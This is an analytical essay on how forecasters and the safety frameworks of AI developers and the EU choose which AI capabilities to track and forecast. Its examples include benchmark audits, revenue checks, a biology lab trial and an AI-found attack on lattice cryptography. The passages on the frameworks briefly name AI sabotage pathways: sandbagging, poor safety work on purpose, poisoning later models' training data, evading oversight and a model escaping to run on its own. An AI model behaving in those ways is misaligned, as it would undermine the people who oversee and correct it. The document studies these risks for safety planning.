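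The AI Digest survey is narrower. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, its five benchmarks relate to AI research and cover machine learning, programming, cybersecurity, computer use and mathematics. The survey focuses on AI research because it is meant to track a worldview in which AI speeds up its own development. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the 2026 survey, which again covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and adds uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. Neither set of questions, the 18 or the 11, covers how well AI can negotiate or look after a patient.

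The six Metaculus entries are too few to represent the site, which also has a whole series on standard tests, *AI Technical Benchmarks*. But they do hint at another selection step, in which forecasters choose which questions to answer. The benchmark question had attracted 143 forecasters and a question about employment in finance and professional services only 11, though the benchmark question may have been open longer.

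### Questions that can be settled and questions that matter

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A question about next year's test score has a clear answer but may have little bearing on a catastrophe in 2050, while a question about the catastrophe is plainly relevant, but nobody can score the forecasts in time to use them. *Long list of AI questions* separates questions that a tournament could settle from those it could not, and calls the boundary fairly arbitrary. For those a tournament could not settle, it suggests a "resolution council", a group of people who agree to make a subjective judgement when the time comes.

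Karger and colleagues want a portfolio with both kinds of question and propose several tools for connecting them. One is a cluster of early warning signs, each closely related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to the other signs. The AI Digest benchmarks do poorly on the second condition. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are quite correlated with scores on the other three, so the five questions provide much less evidence than five independent questions would.

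Another tool is reciprocal scoring, in which organizers divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and each team tries to predict the other's median forecast. The organizers can then score a forecast about 2050 within days. Karger and colleagues admit that agreement between teams may reflect a shared misconception. This is a serious weakness for dealing with selection effects, because two teams that follow the same benchmarks will make the same mistake and still score well.

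The most ambitious tool is the conditional tree, which splits a distant outcome into nearer events that would change people's minds about it. To judge whether an event A is worth asking about, forecasters estimate the chance of outcome X with and without it:

evidence ratio = |mean P(X if A) − mean P(X if not A)| / average SD of the forecasts

In their illustration, X is world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045. Forecasters give it a 45% chance if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and a 10% chance if it does not. If the forecasts within each branch have a standard deviation of 10 points, the ratio is the 35-point difference divided by 10, or 3.5. For the question of whether the Red Sox win the World Series, both chances are 15%, so the ratio is zero. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried the method on the debate about AI risk.

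A tree can filter out irrelevant questions, but it doesn't necessarily widen the range of capabilities. The illustration comes from people who had diagnosed the problem, yet it defines "strong at software engineering" as scoring above 70% on APPS, a programming benchmark that already existed.

When outside data are missing, the expert panel simply asks its own members for their best estimate once the date arrives. This can confuse people. One question asks what share of the panel will say at the end of 2030 that AI progress was slow, moderate or rapid. A forecaster who is certain of moderate progress, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25% for "rapid". Murphy and colleagues nevertheless reported the average answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that respondents probably misread the question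 too, and recommends asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that someone can score. The institute changed the wording but maintained that its main findings stand.

Few of the panel's questions so far cover dangerous capabilities. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a member of the team explains that the institute usually studies risks in separate projects, where it can recruit people who know each risk well. This is sensible, but it means the panel's own forecasting record will mostly cover other topics.

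### Why forecasts came out too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that they were mostly too low. If the tracked domains are the ones where AI progresses fastest, forecasts based on them should instead be too high. Todd, a writer who joined the expert panel in August 2025, had expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The panel's median expert had expected 75% at the end of 2030, and the median member of the public had expected 50%.

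Forecasts about research mathematics were further off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

The forecast of 32% was too low by a larger factor on the log-odds scale than in percentage terms, where the result of 94% was about three times the forecast. The panel's starting score, from April 2025, was 19%. The forecast rise from 19% to 32% is 0.7 in log-odds, while the actual rise to 94% was 4.2, six times as much and in less time.

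Todd gives two reasons for forecasting progress that was too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd set many forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also misjudged low scores. In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% (0.71) is about the same size as one from 10% to 20% (0.81), and much larger than one from 10% to 12% (0.20).

Neither reason has to do with untracked capabilities. Forecasting a tracked series too low is one error, and assuming that other capabilities will keep up with it is another. Forecasters can make both at once. Suppose tracked capabilities, a tenth of the total, improve by 40% a year and the rest by 10%. A forecaster expects 30% for everything:

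| | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | 30% | 40% | 10 points too low |
| Untracked capabilities | 30% | 10% | 20 points too high |
| All capabilities | 30% | 13% | 17 points too high |

Anyone who later scores this forecaster can use only the first row, because nobody measured the others, and will conclude that the forecaster was too cautious. Scored forecasts have gone through the same selection as the benchmarks, so Todd's result neither supports nor refutes the claim that forecasts overstate progress across AI as a whole.

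Todd's own questions lean towards the fast domains. The post discusses five formal forecasts: FrontierMath, the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's time horizon, the share of work done with AI, and company revenue. Three of the five concern mathematics or programming, and both of Todd's clear misses are among them. Most forecasters expected 4% of work tasks to involve AI by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, a much smaller surprise. Todd and most others also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Those effects may just take longer, but so far the big surprises have been on tasks where a program can check the answer.

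The LiveCodeBench miss also rests on very few problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment that this was 5 problems out of 15, and that the four previous leaders had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, so the experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but 15 problems are a shaky basis for saying by how much.

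Who answers matters as well as what someone asks. The 421 people who took the AI Digest survey came mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. These are their median forecasts for the end of 2025, as Epoch AI reports them:

| Benchmark | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
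| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On FrontierMath, where Todd and the expert panel were far off, this group's one-year forecast was almost exactly right, perhaps partly because OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% while the survey was open. Across the five tests, the group was too low twice, too high once and about right twice. Experts, superforecasters and the public generally underestimated AI progress, but enthusiasts forecasting benchmarks one year ahead generally did not.

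The forecasters' largest benchmark error was on cybersecurity, where some of them thought companies would hesitate to report high scores for fear of scrutiny. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high" that year, which it did. A single event can't show that a 30% forecast was wrong, but both forecasts leaned toward underestimating what happened, which is the direction that matters most for safety. A question about persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its risk framework.

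### Revenue as a check

AI companies earn money from whatever customers find useful, so revenue is a partial check from outside the benchmarks. If forecasters had been too low only because their questions concerned the fastest domains, their revenue forecasts should have been about right or too high. They were mostly too low:

| Forecast of annualized revenue | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
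| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| The scenario *AI 2027*: the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Todd: leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Open; Todd may have been too high |

The first miss came partly from stale data, since the survey gave a starting value of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that figure, at the high end of the growth rates respondents mentioned, gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, reports the same pattern on the blog Planned Obsolescence, with forecasts somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

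Revenue growth is evidence against the idea that benchmarks improve while usefulness stands still. It is weaker evidence that AI has become useful across many kinds of work, because revenue is a total and one very valuable use, such as programming, could account for most of its growth. Revenue can also rise without any new capability if more firms adopt existing capabilities or if AI companies devote more of their computing power to customers. And people forecast AI revenue partly because it has grown so fast, which makes it a somewhat selective example of AI progress.

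### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario is useful for studying selection because it contains predictions about many different quantities, all fixed in advance.

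Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared it with events in February 2026. They gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario, and arrived at about 65% overall. The components differed widely:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had 85%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
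- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the scenario's date.
- METR's time horizon moved at 104% of the pace of the forecasters' intended curve but at 66% of the pace of the one they had published by mistake.
- Uplift from AI in software research was far behind, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of what it was at the start.

The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer averaging by category, but a category's score can hide differences between the predictions in it. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that the 80% score for company finances combined revenue, which was ahead of schedule, with valuation, which was behind.

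In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall result to between 70% and 90%, depending on the indicators and the averaging method, and used 75% as its working figure. New data had come in, but the graders had also changed the list of predictions. They dropped some old ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which contained the slow SWE-bench result. Replacing outdated indicators is reasonable, but it means the selection was made partly in hindsight, which may account for some of the apparent speed-up.

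At 75% of the scenario's pace, a company would prefer its AI to all its human programmers by mid-2027, but at 60% this wouldn't happen until early 2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, adopted another indicator, METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress. They take it to imply a 1.7-fold acceleration, which is five months ahead of the scenario, whereas less than three months earlier the broader set of indicators had shown progress to be behind it. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

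### Corrections that forecasters can make now

Forecasters can estimate a series' rate of progress only from measurements made after someone chose to track it. Take an invented ability for which the longest task that AI could complete grew as follows:

| January | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length in minutes | 2 | 4 | 32 | 80 | 200 |

People started to track it in early 2024 because it had jumped eightfold the year before. Over the whole record, it grew 100-fold in four years, or about 3.2-fold a year, which would put it at 2,000 minutes (33 hours) in January 2028. Since early 2024, it has grown 6.25-fold in two years, or 2.5-fold a year, which would put it at 1,250 minutes (21 hours) on the same date.

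The starting value may also be too high. If the 32 minutes in 2024 were partly luck, growth since then looks too slow. Testing the 2024 model again would help correct this. If the repeat gives 24 minutes, the rate is about 2.9-fold a year and the forecast becomes 28 hours. The error bars will be wide because few measurements remain. If progress after the choice is faster than before, the forecaster should use the faster rate. The correction doesn't require pulling every forecast back towards the older, slower trend, which is roughly what Todd did in early 2025.

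A forecaster can use the growth rate of showcase capabilities as an upper estimate of the average rate for capabilities that nobody tracks. If the length of programming tasks that AI can complete doubles three times a year, and tracked domains overstate the average speed by at most a factor of about 2.5, a reasonable range for the average capability is 1.2 to three doublings a year. A single capability could improve faster than that, so someone preparing for a particular danger should plan for at least three doublings a year.

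Question writers can ask about breadth separately. For example, they could randomly draw 100 of the roughly 19,000 tasks on the US Department of Labor's list today and ask how many of them AI will complete as well as an average worker by the end of 2028. Only those 100 tasks would need tests. Murphy and colleagues have started to address breadth by asking experts in free text what AI's main limitations are, then turning the common answers into a question about how many panel members will still consider each one serious in 2030. The list includes poor long-term memory and shallow reasoning outside mathematics and programming. The answers will be opinions, but they concern weaknesses that a list of benchmarks might have missed.

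## Which dangerous capabilities developers and regulators monitor

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that names the capabilities they consider most dangerous and sets thresholds for them. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, so the choice of capabilities affects when those safeguards apply.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports early evidence that Astra, a model then still in development, might reach the highest cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's framework. Partly because of this evidence and partly because of an incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

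Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A capability without a threshold would not start this process, however dangerous it was.

### The lists in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, describes these as areas with "mature evaluations". OpenAI lists five more as research categories, which it studies but does not yet track: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

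The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI does not seem to have replaced it. In May 2026 the company still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August the company said it would revise the framework but gave no date.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

- **Known types of chemical or biological weapon:** AI significantly helps people with a basic technical education to make and use them.
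- **New types of chemical or biological weapon:** AI replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** people rely on AI systems so heavily, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research:** AI can do or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

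Google DeepMind (2025) sets "critical capability levels", which mark the threats that need the strictest precautions. In April 2026 the company added a second kind of threshold in some areas, called "tracked capability levels".

In the European Union, a Code of Practice turns the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models into specific commitments. According to *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), the Code names four main risks and lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities (things a model tends to do) that developers must consider. The list is not exhaustive, and developers must also look for other potential harms before and during development.

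| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | No threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a listed capability |
| Sabotage or loss of control | Research only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
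| Manipulation | Removed in 2025 | No threshold | Yes | Yes |

Biological weapons and automated AI research appear on every list, but the other entries vary depending on who wrote the list. These differences are a reason not to treat any one list as the target population of dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is surprising because its models are among the best at finding software flaws. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but he thinks the company needs to deal with them anyway. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report does cover cyberattacks, as one of seven kinds of harm that also include fraud, surveillance and conventional weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Its proposal for regulating large developers also lists offensive cyber operations among the risks to prioritize. So other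 teams at a company can monitor a capability that its framework omits, but the company then has no threshold for when to act.

### What happened to persuasion

OpenAI's first framework had a category for persuasion. Its highest threshold was a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in the 2025 version, saying that the framework focuses on a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria.

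In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz accepts that society as a whole has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but denies that this excuses OpenAI from testing for it. An AI model that could convince almost anyone of almost anything would seem to be a severe risk by any definition. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories and its attention to self-replication and to models that evade safeguards, while others were concerned about the framework as a whole.

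OpenAI explained the removal by referring to severity and to the criteria in general, which does not support the claim that it dropped the danger because it is hard to measure. The removal ended a series of risk ratings that outsiders had been forecasting.

Persuasion has partly returned to the lists of monitored capabilities. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its critical capabilities in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, so the law has made OpenAI's overall list longer than the one it chose for itself. However, assessing a risk for a regulator is a weaker commitment than setting a threshold that triggers safeguards.

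### Which way the criteria skew the lists

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means that people could not cause the same harm without advanced AI. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic gave its own criteria in its Risk Report of February 2026. It looks for threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging, and where AI clearly adds to the danger. It gives less priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging, unless it has a specific reason to think AI will change that. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether a threat would give little warning.

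A criterion biases the measured rate of progress only if it favours capabilities that improve unusually quickly or slowly. Most of these criteria have no obvious tendency of that kind:

| Criterion | What it tends to leave out | Likely effect on the average speed of listed capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Lesser harms, such as ordinary fraud | None in particular |
| Plausible | Threats that nobody has worked out yet | Unclear |
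| Measurable | Capabilities without a good test | Too fast |
| Net new | Harms that people already cause without AI | Unclear |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harms that build up slowly and that people can undo | Unclear |
| Likely | Threats that seem remote | Too fast |
| Damaging in the past | Attacks with little history | Unclear |
| Little warning | Threats that people would see coming | Possibly too slow |

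A capability that improves quickly can cause harm slowly. Surveillance, for example, might take years to damage a democracy even if AI became good at it within months.

Measurability is the most worrying criterion for choosing which capabilities to monitor, because AI tends to improve faster at tasks that are easy to check. A developer who monitors only capabilities that have a good test will therefore tend to pick faster-improving ones than a developer who chooses by severity alone.

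A list tilted towards fast-improving capabilities isn't necessarily bad for safety, because those capabilities may become dangerous soonest. Anthropic deliberately tilts its list the same way by prioritising likely threats. The risk is that a capability that is hard to test could also improve quickly, and nobody would notice until someone used it.

OpenAI has a good reason to insist on measurement, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Its research categories include some capabilities that are harder to measure, and OpenAI can move one of them to the main list once it has a good test for it.

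Measurability affects what Anthropic tests, although the company does not list it among its criteria. The threshold for automated research covers several fields, but for now Anthropic's evaluations focus on AI research alone, because that field probably suits AI's current strengths and is "more tractable to assess" than the others. Selecting for these two traits makes the tracked capabilities unrepresentative. Anthropic also has a better argument for this focus, that automated AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

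Testing a model in one research field gives weak evidence about its capabilities in others. Anthropic argued in its February report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Selection can also affect when a threshold is met. Anthropic counts its research threshold as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects aggregate AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate. The result depends on which capabilities go into the aggregate. Suppose progress on well-specified tasks doubles from 10 points a year to 20, while progress on tasks that need judgement stays at 5. The aggregate rate doubles if only well-specified tasks are included, but if both kinds have equal weight it rises from 7.5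 to 12.5 points a year, only about 1.7 times the earlier rate. In this case the skewed measure would trigger the precautions early, which is probably better than triggering them late.

Dangerous capabilities that can be measured today may become harder to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. By August it had an internal model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

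Saturation is a more serious problem here than for ordinary benchmarks because it comes just as the capability may be becoming dangerous. Anyone who applied the measurability criterion literally would then drop the capability from the list. When the first evidence on Astra was unclear, OpenAI ran more evaluations instead of dropping the capability.

### An audit of public benchmarks

Prandi and colleagues examined how well popular public benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities in the EU Code. They chose five commonly used benchmarks from the documents of five large developers, then added *Humanity's Last Exam* to see whether a newer one would do better. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total.

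Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read every question and decided which of the Code's 22 categories it tested. One question could count for several categories. These are some of the results:

| Category | Matching questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
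| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned hallucination. This share mostly reflects how the study sorted the questions, rather than how much benchmark designers focused on hallucination. The study counts a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, and about 85% of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects. Fewer than 1% come from TruthfulQA, the only one of the six benchmarks designed to provoke false statements.

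The zeros are more striking, but they also depend on which tests the researchers included. They left out programming and mathematics tests because they considered them less relevant to safety. Programming is a large part of both AI research and hacking, which helps explain the empty or nearly empty rows. SWE-bench and tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, appeared in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents, but neither were among the final six. The study also did not cover public tests of cybersecurity and machine-learning research, such as Cybench and RE-Bench.

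The model's sorting of questions is hard to verify for weapons, cyber capabilities and autonomy, the categories that matter most. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the model agreed with them well, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) But the sample contains only about one question in 330, so it probably included none of the 53 questions that the model assigned to those three categories. The agreement is therefore almost no evidence of how well the model recognizes such questions. A judge with a broader definition could have counted far more of them, since MMLU has whole sections on virology and computer security.

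The study gives a summary figure of 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation. The researchers calculated this by adding up the matches for several related categories, mainly hallucination and bias, and dividing the sum by the total number of questions, so it does not measure how much of the risk the benchmarks test. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception.

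The study also could not include developers' private tests, which often inform decisions about thresholds, so it may have missed tests for loss of control. But someone who followed only the best-known general benchmarks of 2025 would have learned almost nothing about loss of control. No newer audit of this kind seems to exist, even though the main benchmarks have changed almost completely since then.

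### Written biology tests and laboratory work

Even when a capability has many tests, they may be the wrong kind. People worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but the convenient test is a written exam, which a program can grade within minutes and developers can repeat on every new model. Scores on *Humanity's Last Exam*, which includes biology, have risen steeply since early 2025.

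The exam leaves out many of the steps in making a weapon. A person has to ask the right question, understand the answer, obtain materials and carry out delicate work by hand, often several times before it succeeds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested some of these steps in a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

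OpenAI had raised its risk rating for biological and chemical threats to "high" in 2025. That rating is consistent with the trial, because a company that takes precautions when it can't rule out a danger will sometimes act too early. But the trial is a good reason not to estimate danger from exam scores.

The trial is weaker evidence that AI gave no help. If half the participants had AI and it doubled their chance of finishing from 5% to 10%, a trial of this size would show a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. Doubling the number of people who can do such work would matter a great deal.

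The trial also studied novices. It is relevant to Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which concerns people with a basic technical education, though they may know more than the participants did. It is much less relevant to the threshold for new weapons, which concerns well-funded teams that would use AI in place of a world-leading specialist.

A laboratory trial takes months, and by the time its results come out, developers have released better models. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a single measurement of models that were already old when they published it. A forecaster who wants a trend has to use exam scores, which are tracked over time, even though the trial is closer to the outcome people fear. Repeating the same laboratory tasks with each year's best model would be expensive, but it would show whether laboratory performance is improving along with exam scores.

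### An attack on lattice cryptography

In November 2026 AI produced a potentially dangerous result in an area that the frameworks barely mention. Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

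A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. These methods' security depends on how hard certain puzzles about the grid are to solve, such as finding a very short route from one point to another. The new attack is a quantum algorithm that solves some of these puzzles in quasi-polynomial time when the lattice has extra structure. As a rough illustration, for a puzzle of size 1,024, an exponential method might need 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and a quasi-polynomial one about 2¹⁰⁰, which is still far too many for any computer.

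The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two main US standards based on lattices, but the panel expects the attack to improve.

No framework seems to have named cryptanalysis, or codebreaking, as a capability to watch. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold concerns finding and exploiting security flaws in systems. The EU Code's cyber category, as Prandi and colleagues summarize it, covers finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and helping with attacks. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, and its examples of research fields that could threaten international security do not include cryptography. A new mathematical attack could fit under any of these headings if they are read broadly, but that doesn't guarantee that a test for it exists. If each heading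 on a list included 50 capabilities and tests existed for ten of them, the tests would cover every heading but only a fifth of the capabilities.

Public forecasters don't seem to have asked when AI would find such an attack either, but researchers had begun to measure a closely related ability. In the July 2026 benchmark of 191 cryptanalysis tasks, published four months before the lattice papers, leading models broke most of the designs with known weaknesses. Anyone who followed the benchmark had some warning, although finding a known weakness is easier than finding one that experts have missed for years.

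The usual explanation for gaps in tracking does not account well for the absence of cryptanalysis. Cryptanalysis is mathematical, a computer can often check the result, and AI probably improves at it quickly for the same reasons it improves at the rest of mathematics. It could have passed all five of OpenAI's tests. An attack on a widely used standard would be plausible and severe, no existing tool could do the same, and nobody could undo the harm to messages that an attacker had already recorded. The most likely reason it is missing is that nobody thought of it as a separate danger. Anthropic also gives lower priority to historically rare attacks, which may have contributed, since mathematicians seldom break a major encryption standard.

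This is a single case, and people noticed it because AI succeeded, so it can't show how many other dangers the lists miss. But it shows that a list can omit a capability that is improving quickly and easy to measure, as well as one that is vague and improving slowly.

### The case for short lists

Anthropic defends its short list by arguing that concentrating on a few threats is a more promising way to develop strong safeguards than spreading its effort thinly over many, and that these safeguards often help with other threats too. In its February report, for example, it divides the threat of sabotage into eight pathways, including deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoned training data for later models and a model that escapes to run on its own. Analysing even one pathway requires evidence about what models can do, how they tend to behave and what the monitoring would catch.

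Monitoring dangerous capabilities is expensive. Anthropic's subject specialists have to produce a risk report every three to six months, and OpenAI's monitoring alone uses a substantial amount of computing power. A shortage of experts may limit this work even more than expense does. Designing a meaningful test for biological attacks requires knowing how such an attack would proceed, and few people do. Without those people, a longer list of monitored capabilities could give false reassurance. The 17 questions on weapons of mass destruction in the public benchmarks provide some coverage, but a model's score on them is too weak a basis for any decision.

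These are good arguments for limiting the number of threats that get full safeguards, but less convincing ones for limiting what developers test, because a rough test takes much less work than a year of threat analysis and monitoring. The test would only need to show that a capability had begun to improve, so that specialists could look more closely. OpenAI already has research categories for some dangers that get attention but not full tracking, and these could easily have included a few dozen cryptanalysis problems run on every new model.

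## How to build a sampling frame for dangerous capabilities

Cryptanalysis was missing from the safety frameworks even though a test for it would have been easy to build. Developers could add it now, but that wouldn't show how many other dangers are missing, because people who extend a list add the dangers they think of. Estimating how many are missing requires a much broader list and a way of picking tests from it that doesn't depend on anyone's hunches.

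No developer or regulator seems to do this for dangerous capabilities, but the methods and source material exist. Survey statisticians know how to draw conclusions about a whole list from a sample of its items, and security and risk researchers have compiled long lists of attacks and harms. Nobody has yet tested the two together.

The closest published proposal is probably that of Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, who want to test AI agents on a representative range of situations. They would divide the possible situations by features such as type of task and severity of failure, then choose the set of scenarios that maximizes

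α × coverage + β × risk + η × combined pressures − γ × redundancy

They tried parts of this on 13 AI systems with 100 scenarios they wrote by hand. They want to find out whether agents behave well, whereas a frame of dangerous capabilities would show what AI could help an attacker do. They choose scenarios by a formula rather than at random, so no scenario has a known inclusion probability, and nobody can calculate how far the chosen scenarios might differ from the rest.

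In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) treat a full set of tasks as a population and provide statistical methods for estimating performance on it from a random sample. But they start from existing collections of tasks, so they don't have to decide which dangers to include. *FUSE* (2026) describes current tests of dangerous capabilities as specific to one developer, limited to one capability, or impossible to combine into a single profile. A shared sampling frame would be one way to combine them.

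### The unit and the target population

A workable item on the list is one step in a route to harm, together with the kind of person or AI system that takes it. In a ransomware attack on a small company, for example, one step is writing a message that persuades an employee to open a file, and another is spreading from the first infected computer to others. "Cyberattacks" is too broad to be one item, because a model may be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at staying hidden, and a single test question is too narrow.

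Risk modellers already work with steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks estimators how often a given type of attacker would succeed at one step of an attack with help from a model of a given ability. Working with steps also shows which one most limits an attack. Suppose an attack has five steps, and AI raises the chance of success from 50% to 90% on four of them but leaves the fifth at 1%. The chance of completing all five rises about tenfold but stays below 1%. Testing only the first four steps would make the attack look likely, while testing only the fifth would miss the increase.

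The target population needs a written definition, such as every step at which AI could substantially raise the chance that someone causes at least 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. This is a lower bar than OpenAI's "thousands of deaths", so the list would include dangers that fall just short of the worst category. The definition should also set one human standard for crossing a threshold and use it for every item. For example, an item could count as crossing when a beginner with AI succeeds as often as a typical professional without it. If each test had its own standard, the share of items that cross would partly reflect how strict the test writers were.

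A hospital study shows how much the initial scope matters. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, asked two groups of five people to list the risks in a service for patients on blood-thinning drugs. Both groups worked from the same diagram of tasks, which covered only what the service controlled. Both lists largely omitted communication with family doctors, although earlier investigations had found it to be a key problem. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety. One group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set this aside because it didn't fit the procedure.

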